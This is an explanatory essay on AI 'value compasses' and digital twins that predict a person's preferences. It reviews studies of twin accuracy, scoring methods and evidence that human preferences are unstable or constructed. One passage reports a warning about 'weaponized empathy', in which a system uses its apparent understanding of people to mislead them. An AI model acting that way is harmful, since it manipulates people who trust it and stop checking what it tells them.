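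### When words and actions disagree

People often say they will do one thing and then do another. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, studied how much weight language models give to such statements. They used records of 42 students at a Chinese university, who each played a six-round game against each of five AI agents. In every round, the student could talk to the agent before both chose whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each earned two points, but a player who defected against a cooperator earned three and the cooperator earned none. The students therefore had a reason to promise cooperation and then defect, which they did after 28% of such promises.

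Eight language models then predicted each choice. Given only the record of the students' earlier decisions, they ranked a random cooperative choice above a random defection 80% of the time. Given only the conversations, they did so 70% of the time, and given both, 79%. Adding the conversations to the record therefore did not measurably improve the predictions.

Once the models had a round's conversation as well as the game's record, they largely predicted that students would do what they had announced. In rounds where a student had announced a decision, adding the conversation raised overall accuracy only from 73% to 74%. Accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when the student kept their word, but fell from 65% to 17% when they broke it.

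The models were right to give the announcements some weight, but they gave them too much. When students announced a choice they hadn't yet made in that game, the models put the chance that they would keep their word at 13% based on past decisions alone, and at 69% after reading the conversation. The students kept it 40% of the time, though that figure comes from only 53 rounds. When the researchers listed what each student had said in every earlier round next to what the student then did, the average prediction fell from 69% to 40%. Giving the models the earlier conversations without the outcomes beside them lowered it only to 60%.

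The models also underestimated how much students' cooperation varied between agents. Students cooperated in 71% of rounds with an agent designed to be agreeable and in 55% with an extraverted one, but the models predicted 65% and 63%. Similarly, how Ana treats her landlord may be a poor guide to how she treats her sister, even if the compass has records of both.

Ana has no reason to bluff her own compass, so her resolutions are probably more sincere than promises in a game. But people break sincere resolutions too, and a list of what she resolved and what she then did would help the compass predict whether "no crisps tonight" will last until eleven. The compass would still need a way to interpret her failures. If she has broken ten resolutions, she may not care much about giving up crisps, or she may care a great deal and need a delegate that stops buying them.

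## How well such models predict the person

Whether a compass learns from Ana's answers, her receipts or both, the basic test is to hide some of her answers and see how well it predicts them. Most of the evidence comes from digital twins, which are language models that read data about a real person and try to answer new questions as that person would. Some studies suggest that twins are almost as reliable as the people themselves, while others find that they hardly differ from a generic chatbot. The studies disagree partly because researchers score the predictions differently.

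### How to score a prediction

Raw accuracy is the share of answers that a model predicts correctly. For answers on a scale, researchers often give partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range

If Ana answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 5, it scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. This formula makes scores look high, because a program that always answered 4 would get at least 0.5 on every question.

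A model can also be highly accurate without any information about the individual. If, on average, 85% of people give the more common answer to each question in a yes-or-no survey, a program that always gives that answer will be right about 85% of the time. It will be wrong about Ana whenever she differs from the majority, and those are the questions that require a compass of her own.

People also contradict themselves, through carelessness or because they have no settled preference. Some studies therefore divide the model's accuracy by the person's test-retest reliability, which is how often she gives the same answer when asked the same question again. If Ana repeats 90% of her answers after two weeks, the program that always gives the common answer gets a normalised accuracy of 0.85 / 0.90 = 0.94. That sounds as if it knew her almost as well as she knows herself. A more informative measure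 starts from the common answer:

share of gap closed = (model − common answer) / (retest − common answer)

The same program now scores 0, and a model that is right 88% of the time scores 0.6.

A model can also match Ana's answers more often than she repeats them herself. Suppose each of her yes-or-no answers has an 11% chance of being a slip. She will then repeat herself about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), but a model that knew her real preferences would match 89% of her answers. A model with a normalised accuracy of 1 can therefore still make a fair number of avoidable mistakes.

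Correlation across people measures how well the model distinguishes one person from another on a given question. Suppose Ana rates her trust in online shops at 2 out of 7 and her neighbour rates his at 4. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point for each person, and so is a model that predicts 3 for Ana and 5 for her neighbour. The two models are equally accurate, but only the second correctly predicts that the neighbour is more trusting. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise exactly in step with the answers, and 0 means they have no such relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions account for.

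Ana's delegate needs to predict whether she prefers soup to pizza, and seldom whether she likes soup more than her neighbour does. A correlation across one person's answers comes closer to measuring how well it does this, but any program can score well on that measure by predicting preferences most people share, such as holidays over dental work. A program can't score well on correlation across people by treating everyone alike.

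### Interviews with a thousand people

The best-known early success is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and their views on current issues. The researchers then gave each transcript, averaging about 6,500 words, to a language model and told it to answer as that person. The test included 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. Participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

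The model predicted the person's answer 68.85% of the time, and people repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time, giving a normalised accuracy of 0.85. A version given only each person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so most of the 0.85 did not depend on the interview. With a random 80% of the interview transcript removed, the model still scored 0.79.

In 2026 the team rewrote the paper around a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They removed 27 questions that closely resembled ones in the interview and reported how often guessing the most common answer would have been right. The last two columns below are calculated from their average accuracies.

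| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Divided by retest | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

A program that knew nothing about anyone would have had a normalised accuracy of 0.75, so this measure can make a model seem better at predicting a person than it is. Even so, closing two-thirds of the gap is good evidence that a model can learn a lot about an individual. The newer model seems to have helped little, since accuracy with the interview alone barely rose, although removing the 27 questions probably made the test harder. Adding the person's other survey answers helped more.

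The good result may depend on how closely the data matched the test. In the interviews, people stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten. The survey data came from the same questionnaires as the test, minus the questions being predicted. If Ana's compass includes her views on five taxes, predicting her view on a sixth is fairly easy.

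Five games played for real money were a harder test. Players decided, for instance, how much to share with a stranger or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the model with interview and survey data had an error of 0.29. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later. So even with two hours of conversation and a long survey, the model was no better than the average at predicting what people would do with money, which is a large part of what a delegate would have to predict.

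Several of the researchers have stakes in companies that build simulations of people. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before those companies existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Twins in new situations

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, got a much weaker result. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *Digital Twins Are Funhouse Mirrors*. The study covers 1,784 Americans who had each answered 500 questions in four sessions totalling about two and a half hours. More than half the questions were about personality, and the rest covered demographics, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and risk, and reactions to classic psychology experiments.

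The same people then took part in 19 new studies on topics such as sharing news, applying for jobs, online privacy and luxury goods. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's 500 answers and had it complete the new studies as that person's twin. They had preregistered 164 outcomes to compare. Accuracy here includes partial credit.

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
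| All 500 answers | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 |

An accuracy of 0.748 corresponds to an average error of about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. This accuracy is 0.119 higher than that of random answers, but the model was already 0.105 above random without any data about the person. Personal data therefore added only 0.014, or about 12% of the gain over random. Nearly all of that came from demographics. The other 486 answers added 0.002, about a hundredth of a point on the seven-point scale, which could easily be luck.

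Personal data made more difference to the correlation across people, which averaged 0.197 with all the data and 0.145 with demographics alone. Squared, these correlations account for about 4% and 2% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins captured a little of how individuals differ. Correlations were higher for questions about personality and social behaviour, and lower for questions about politics and those where one answer makes a person look good.

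On a few outcomes, the twins' predictions distinguished between people quite well. For ratings of how much people felt a lack of control, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555. Accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907, because the twins ranked people roughly correctly but still missed their exact ratings.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which the twins misrepresented the people they modelled. The first two are that the twins were too similar to each other and relied too much on stereotypes. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers were on average 0.252 away from the person's, but only 0.175 away from those of a model given no information about the person and 0.132 away from those of a model given only demographics. Some of the 0.252 would remain even with a perfect twin, because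 people make slips when they answer. In an earlier study of the same panel, with different questions, people's own repeated answers were about 0.18 apart. The comparison is therefore somewhat harsh on the twins, but that doesn't explain why the other 486 answers made so little difference to them.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education or higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. If the same holds for value compasses, they will work worst for people with unusual views, who have the most to gain from them.

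The fourth distortion is a consistent slant in the twins' answers. Twins were more likely than the people they represented to answer that others are fair and can be trusted. Their answers also showed more acceptance of algorithms in hiring and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. A compass with this slant might share Ana's data more freely than she would, and this could go unnoticed because each decision would look reasonable.

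Finally, the twins' answers were too rational and too well informed. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to give it when the participants did not. They also tended to reproduce published findings instead of what the participants did. For example, people often stay with a preselected option, and a famous study found this effect in organ donation. In the new experiments, participants showed the effect when choosing a green energy plan but not when deciding about organ donation, while the twins showed it only for organ donation.

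### Would a better model help?

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the panel's data. Ordinary GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, gave the best overall result. With its randomness setting at zero, it had an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. A summary one-tenth as long as the full data worked about as well.

The personal data may have been a bigger limit than the model. The researchers also trained XGBoost, a standard statistical learning program, on other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 people to learn from and all 500 answers about each, its correlation stayed below 0.29, which means it explained at most about 8% of the variation. Perhaps personality tests and reasoning puzzles don't reveal much about whether someone will share a news story. The twins, which hadn't seen anyone's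 answer to the question, matched a version of XGBoost trained on about 180 people. That is an advantage for a compass, because for many of Ana's choices there will be no other people's answers to learn from.

Tests of other models on the panel's original questions were no more encouraging. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested six models, mostly from Chinese developers, on 17 tasks. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, close to the 71.7% the panel's creators reported. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than those from random answers. Correlations across one person's answers were much higher.

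This last difference explains part of the gap between the two large studies. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question, while Park and colleagues calculated them across questions for each person. In the 2026 version of Park's study, the predictions of a model given only demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five personality traits. Its average error was 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as if it had predicted the average score for everyone. Despite the high correlation, the model was almost no help in predicting how far each person's traits were from the average.

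The choice of questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues mostly asked about attitudes, and their data covered similar topics, while Peng and colleagues put people in new situations. In a test by Zhang and Ma, a model given only the information most relevant to someone's personality predicted their personality answers almost as well as one given everything. If Ana's compass has to choose between charities, a few questions about charities would then help it more than hundreds about her temperament.

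Park and colleagues also used Claude Opus 5.5 to check for the distortions. With only demographics, its answers matched a generic model's 75% of the time and the person's own 61% of the time. With interview and survey data, they matched the generic model's 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. The extra data roughly halved most of the statistical distortions the team measured, such as the lack of variety, but did not reduce excessive rationality in the money games. Training a smaller model on the participants' own choices replaced that bias with excessive generosity.

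This result shows that twins don't have to be stereotypes when the data suit the questions. It can't show how well Claude Opus 5.5 would have done on the 164 outcomes in Peng's study, because the people, data and questions all differed.

### Predicting values

A value compass has to predict a person's values as well as their opinions and behaviour. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the World Values Survey. The study turned each respondent's answers into statements such as "I rarely attend religious services". A model read up to 200 of one person's statements and then chose which of several new statements that person would agree with. The test covered 800 people from around the world. The easier version counted answers on the same side of an issue, such as "very satisfied" and "somewhat satisfied",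 as the same answer, while the harder version kept them separate.

| Method | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
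| Small language model trained on the survey | 74.7% | 60.6% |

Given 200 of a person's statements, GPT-4o predicted that person's answers less accurately than a program that gave everyone the world's most common answer. In the harder version, it was less accurate with the statements than with demographics alone. The statements were still informative. A simple program used them to find the respondents who had agreed with the person most often, and copied what most of those people said. It was 10 points more accurate than GPT-4o in the easier version and 24 points more accurate in the harder one.

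GPT-4o is old, and newer models may make better use of the statements. But the result fits the earlier evidence that a compass learns most efficiently when it starts with information about which preferences go together. The small trained model learned this from other people's survey answers, which GPT-4o didn't have. Jiang and colleagues used the small model to explore patterns in human values and find out how predictable the answers are. Even in the easier version, it failed to predict about a quarter of them.

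A written value profile keeps about 70% of the useful information in examples of a person's past ratings, measured as improvement in prediction, in bits. Suppose a model with no information about Ana gives a 50% chance to the rating she chose, and examples of her past ratings raise that to 70%. A profile that kept 70% of the improvement would raise the chance from 50% to about 63%. If the examples improved prediction only slightly, a profile that kept 70% of that improvement would still predict poorly.

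Profiles contained more useful information than demographics. Grouping people with similar profiles also explained their disagreements better than the most predictive demographic grouping did. The predictions were well calibrated too, meaning that ratings the model gave a 70% chance came up about 70% of the time. Calibration may be as important as accuracy for a delegate, because the delegate could act when the compass gives a high probability and ask Ana when it doesn't.

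### When people recognise themselves

Researchers can also show people an AI's account of their values and ask whether it is right. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, did this with 20 people who had each sent a chatbot an average of about 160 messages over a month. In a two-hour interview, each person saw a map of the topics that seemed to matter to them, answers the AI had written in their place, and its explanations of how it had reached its conclusions. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

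People recognising themselves in an AI's description of their values is weaker evidence than a correct prediction. People also recognise themselves in horoscopes, and a description such as "you value your independence but care deeply about your family" would suit almost anyone. Someone who sees the AI's reasoning before judging its conclusion may find the conclusion more convincing than they should. Believing that AI can understand human values in general is also different from confirming that it understood one's own.

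Yun and colleagues also had the AI fill in a 57-item values questionnaire for each participant. Its scores matched the participants' own only moderately. It tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction (independence in thought and action) and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Some participants complained that it read too much into things they happened to mention, or missed cultural nuances.

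The participants' reactions are still useful for finding errors that a score doesn't show. They most readily accepted an answer written in their name when it matched both the side they would have taken and how strongly they would have put the point. If Ana mildly prefers one candidate for a job and her delegate writes a passionate recommendation, it has predicted her choice correctly but misrepresented how strongly she feels. Yun and colleagues also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to mislead them. This could work because people who feel understood may stop checking what the system tells them.

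### Patients who cannot answer

In 2024, the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor" for patients who have lost the capacity to decide about their treatment. The predictor would be a language model trained on a patient's own writing and past decisions, using sources such as emails, social media posts and medical records, to estimate what the patient would have chosen. An older proposal relied instead on surveys of what patients of the same age, sex and background tend to want.

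When patients can't choose their own treatment, relatives usually have to decide for them. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other representatives correctly predicted patients' treatment choices about 68% of the time, so a model might help without being very accurate. But both the relatives' score and a model's are hard to interpret without knowing how often always guessing the most common choice would be right. Researchers could find out by asking the same treatment questions of patients who can still answer, their relatives and the model.

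The personalised version is worth its extra cost and intrusion only if it predicts better than the older kind. The two large studies of digital twins suggest that this will depend on whether the patient's records include anything about illness, dependence and death. One long conversation about how a parent died could add much more to what the patient's age and religion already reveal than years of emails about work.

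The direction of the errors also matters. In one task Zhang and Ma used, people decide whether to accept a vaccine in an imaginary scenario, and about 45% typically refuse. Digital twins based on five of the six models refused in only 0.2% to 9.4% of cases. A patient preference predictor with the same bias would predict consent for many people who would have refused treatment.

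## Whether people have stable preferences to report

Tests of digital twins treat the person's own answer as the correct one, which assumes the person had a preference before anyone asked. Many psychologists think people often have none and work out an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. They call the result a constructed preference. If most of Ana's 5,000 preferences are like this, her compass partly reflects the wording of the questions used to build it.

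It is hard to deny that people lack stable preferences about some questions. *One-step hypothetical preferences*, an online essay, points out that only a few of a person's preferences are on their mind at any moment. Ana isn't thinking about her taste in music while she does her taxes, but she could answer a question about it. Other questions are new to the person, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. The essay predicts that answers to these will vary with wording and timing, though not at random. Asking such a question partly reveals a preference the person already has and partly makes them form one.

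### Choosing and pricing

The best-known evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling experiments. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired safe bets with risky ones of about the same average value. One safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet paired with it offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

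In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the risky one. They chose the risky bet but priced the safe one higher in only 6% of cases. Carelessness alone is unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. The students also rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not their prices later contradicted them.

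Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. On average, the students priced the risky bets $3.56 above what they were worth and the safe bets 7 cents below. When other students named the most they would pay to play each bet, the contradiction fell to 51% of cases. The rate was 56% among 14 students who received careful instructions and played for real money.

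Repeating a question may not reveal that a person's preferences depend on how the question is asked. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose a near-certain 400 points over a 31% chance of 1,600 points all three times he was asked. But when he priced the bets, he valued the near-certain one at 400 points every time and the other at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with both his choices and his prices.

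This result has replicated well. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among casino customers in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding but confirmed it. So if Ana's compass combines choices she makes with values she states in euros, the two methods may rank the same two items in opposite orders.

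### Arbitrary prices and swapped answers

The social security experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite comes from a 2003 paper by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. They showed business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

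The students still tended to offer more for the better wine, whatever their digits. Ariely and colleagues call this "coherent arbitrariness", meaning that the overall level of the prices is arbitrary but the differences between them make sense. A compass that only checked Ana's answers for consistency would therefore not detect that they had all started from an arbitrary number.

Later experiments found that arbitrary numbers had smaller effects on prices. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only weak effects for ordinary goods and lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis and other colleagues repeated a different experiment from the original paper, in which people set a price for listening to unpleasant noises, and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Arbitrary numbers probably influence what people will pay, but by much less than the gap between $16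 and $56 suggests.

People can fail to notice when the option they chose is swapped for one they rejected, an effect called choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at once in only 13% of these trials. Many justified a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had.

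Hall and colleagues did something similar with moral opinions in 2012. After 160 people rated how far they agreed with 12 statements, a hidden slip of paper reversed the meaning of two of them. When the participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and 53% argued clearly at least once for the opposite of what they had originally said. The original team and others have since found choice blindness with food, voices and political opinions, although the share of people who notice varies a lot.

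These experiments are weaker evidence that the first answer was arbitrary, because a person can prefer one face and still fail to notice a swap. But they show that people can sincerely give reasons for choices they never made, so Ana's explanation of an answer doesn't prove that the answer was settled. Johansson and colleagues later found that people who had accepted the wrong photograph were more likely to prefer that face when they chose again. If Ana's compass showed her a mistaken record of her views, she might defend it and come to agree with it.

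### How often people repeat themselves

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 52 participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how long they had been waiting and how many years of life they would gain. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled.

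Almost everyone agreed about three of the pairs, and on those, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the other three, which divided opinion, they gave it 86% to 88% of the time. These figures make people seem more consistent than they are, because a person's usual answer can't come up less than half the time. Someone who gives it 86% of the time would give the same answer on two occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

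People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. For one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. Participants also changed their answers more often when the weights implied by their other choices made the two patients nearly equal. Many of the changes therefore look like close calls, and some participants may have been indifferent between the patients.

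Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time. Models of an imaginary person who followed fixed rules agreed 89% of the time, so roughly half of the disagreement would have occurred even if people had answered perfectly consistently. Models of two different people agreed 73% of the time, but comparing this with the 80% is misleading because these models were trained on all of each person's sessions and so had more data. The small gap therefore doesn't show that people agree with themselves hardly more than with a stranger.

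The participants had nothing at stake, and other moral questions may give different results. But Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their verdict on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

Much larger studies have examined attitudes to risk. In 2025, Alexandra Bagaïni, Rui Mata and colleagues combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from over half a million people. People's reports of how willing they were to take risks, or how often they took them, were more stable over time than their choices in gambling tasks. The measures also agreed poorly with each other. So Ana may describe herself as cautious every year but take risks with her savings.

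Broad values seem to be more stable than particular choices. Ana may care about her health just as much every year without having a settled preference about whether to eat crisps. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that people largely kept their positions relative to each other on Schwartz's main value dimensions. Part of this stability comes from averaging several questions, which reduces the effect of slips in single answers. If answers to one question correlate at 0.5 with the same people's later answers, the average of four similar questions correlates at 0.8 (4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5)).

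### Noise or real inconsistency

A person who keeps changing their answers may still have a consistent ranking every time they choose. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her preferences seem circular because she always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day.

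A mixture of consistent rankings can't produce every pattern of choices, though. For any three options, it has to satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Suppose someone picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Each preference is reversed 10% of the time, so both hold at least 80% of the time. Whenever both hold, a consistent ranking also puts A over C, so someone whose rankings were always consistent would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If this person does so only 70% of the time, some of their rankings must have been circular.

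In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported circular preferences in eight students, whom he had selected from 18 because they seemed prone to them. Each student chose between every pair of five gambles 20 times. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data, only one of the eight had broken the limit by more than chance could easily explain. They then ran a similar experiment with 18 students they had not screened, using three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two broke the limit significantly, both from the same student. With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce two or three.

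Other researchers dispute this conclusion. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, review six repetitions of Tversky's task and find many people whose majority choices form predictable circles. But the adviser's majority choices also form a circle, so this pattern doesn't prove that anyone's ranking was circular when they chose. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, challenges the assumption that people draw a new ranking at random for every choice. The test can also miss real circles. Someone who followed a circular ranking half the time and its reverse otherwise would choose each option in a pair half the time and pass. Still, *Risky decision making* reports that recent attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern have failed, so truly circular preferences are probably uncommon, at least for simple gambles. Conflicting criteria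 are one possible cause of them.

This only partly supports a value compass, because Regenwetter and colleagues defend the idea that people have consistent rankings by allowing the ranking to change from one choice to the next. Even if Ana always has a ranking, storing just one in her compass could be a mistake. Random variation also doesn't explain the contradiction between choosing and pricing, because that contradiction runs mostly in one direction.

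### Ana's two answers about organ donation

Suppose Ana answers yes to the survey question "Would you like to save lives by donating your organs after your death?" A month later, she answers no to a question on a form, "May surgeons remove your organs after your death?" Both questions describe the same operation. How her compass should represent her preference depends on whether one of these answers is a mistake.

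Many economists who study welfare would assume that it is, and that Ana's true preference can be recovered. This view fits much of the evidence. People are very consistent when one option is clearly better for them, and some of their errors follow known patterns that a program could correct. If people overvalue risky bets when asked to price them, for instance, the program can adjust for that. Ana may have said no because she wrongly believes that doctors try less hard to save registered donors. If she learns that this is false and says yes to both wordings, it seems fair to call her earlier no a mistake.

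This view is harder to defend if Ana has no false beliefs. One wording reminds her that donation helps people, the other that it involves cutting up her body, and both are true. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that her behaviour alone can't show which answer is biased. Another possible method is to give more weight to slow decisions, but in the kidney study the slower answers tended to be the unusual ones. If Ana took longer over the second form, she may only have found the decision difficult.

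Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) argue that there may be no true preference to recover. They criticise economists for picturing a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, whose real preferences would emerge if someone removed the errors. A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is displayed at the front, and fruit when the fruit is there. Better information, attention and self-control would not necessarily change this, because the customer could reason perfectly and still feel more like cake when it is in front.

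On this view, Ana would say yes to one question and no to the other, and there is no further fact about which answer she really wants. Her compass can predict both answers, but it has no basis for choosing one as her real preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner agent. That is a fair defence of correcting a false belief about doctors, but it doesn't settle a case in which Ana has made no mistake. Infante and colleagues' position also gives a compass little guidance when nobody can ask Ana, for example if she dies in an accident and the hospital needs a yes or a no.

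Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, offer a different interpretation, in which preferences are evidence of a person's values and reasons. Like Edelman and colleagues, they object that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model a decision in three stages:

1. Evaluate: judge each option separately by each value that applies, such as helpfulness or honesty.
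2. Commensurate: weigh these judgements against each other in the context, where possible, and leave the options unranked where it isn't.
3. Decide: choose an action based on the resulting order, which may have gaps.

In the first stage, then, Ana's two answers don't contradict each other. She wants to help strangers, and she dislikes the thought of surgeons cutting up her body. Each wording brings one of these considerations to mind and gives it more weight in the second stage. Her compass could store both, show them to her together and ask how she weighs them. If she still can't say, it should record a gap. People do seem to have such gaps. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that people have incomplete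 preferences.

This interpretation is the most useful for building a compass, because it explains both answers and suggests what to ask next. But it assumes that Ana's values are steadier than her choices, and the swapped moral opinions give reason to doubt that. Someone who can be led to argue against their own principle may also invent a reason for refusing donation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the three stages as a way to model decisions, but don't test whether they predict people's answers. They also accept that people often act from habit without going through the stages. Anyone building a compass this way should therefore test Ana's stated reasons like any other answer, by checking whether they help to predict what she says next.

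### What a compass should store

Whichever interpretation is right, a compass needs to store more than a single yes or no. Building one requires asking important questions more than once and in more than one wording, because repeating the same wording can't distinguish a firm preference from a consistent response to one phrase. Suppose Ana answered a question about organ donation ten times in each wording, without remembering her earlier answers.

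| Yes to "save lives" | Yes to "remove organs" | Likely explanation | What the compass should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | A settled preference with occasional slips | Record a yes |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | A close call, or no preference | Record the spread and ask her before acting |
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | The wording decides which consideration counts | Show her both wordings together and record her reasons |

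The last two rows both average 50%, so a compass that stored only the average would treat them as the same. People wouldn't put up with twenty questions about one decision, so the compass could repeat a small sample of questions from each area of life and assume that answers to similar questions are about as reliable. It should space out the repeats and mix them with unrelated questions, as Regenwetter and colleagues did to keep people from remembering their earlier choices.

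The context stored with each answer should include the exact wording, the order of the options and anything relevant that Ana was doing. The student could predict only two-thirds of the adviser's choices until he knew where she taught each day, and then he could predict all of them. Some of Ana's apparent inconsistency will probably disappear in the same way, and the rest will show how confident the compass should be.

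This matters more when a program chooses its questions adaptively, based on earlier answers. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close cases reveal the most about how a person makes trade-offs, but that people also change their answers to them most often. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the benefit of choosing questions adaptively depends on how much the person's answers are likely to vary. A program that assumed Ana was always consistent could rule out her real preferences because of one unusual answer.

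Finally, the compass should mark answers that Ana probably made up on the spot. To help identify them, Ana can say whether she had considered the question before, and she can also reply that she has no preference or hasn't decided. An answer is more likely to be made up if it changes with the wording of the question or follows a long pause, although a pause may only mean that the choice is close. A delegate could still use such answers to pick a snack, because it matters little if Ana would have chosen differently the next day. If her answers about organ donation conflict, her relatives should be able to see both the yes and the no.

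## Updating the model as the person changes

Ana's answers may also differ because she has changed since her first answer. If her compass never updates, it will keep ordering the food she liked two years ago, but if it updates too quickly, one odd week could outweigh years of records.

Suppose her records cover 60 meals. She chose the vegetarian dish in 10 of the first 50, and then in 8 of the last 10. If every meal counts equally, the compass gives an 18 in 60 chance, or 30%, that she will choose the vegetarian dish next time. It could instead discount older meals. With a discount factor of 0.9, the latest meal has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on:

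estimate = total weight of the vegetarian meals / total weight of all the meals

If her vegetarian choices are evenly spread within each period, the last 10 meals have a combined weight of about 6.5 and the first 50 about 3.5. The estimate is then (0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 3.5) / 10, or about 59%. Other factors give other answers, and they also differ in what happens if Ana then chooses the vegetarian dish in only 2 of the next 10 meals:

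| Discount factor | Estimate now | Estimate after 2 of the next 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 30% | 29% |
| 0.98 | 36% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 26% |

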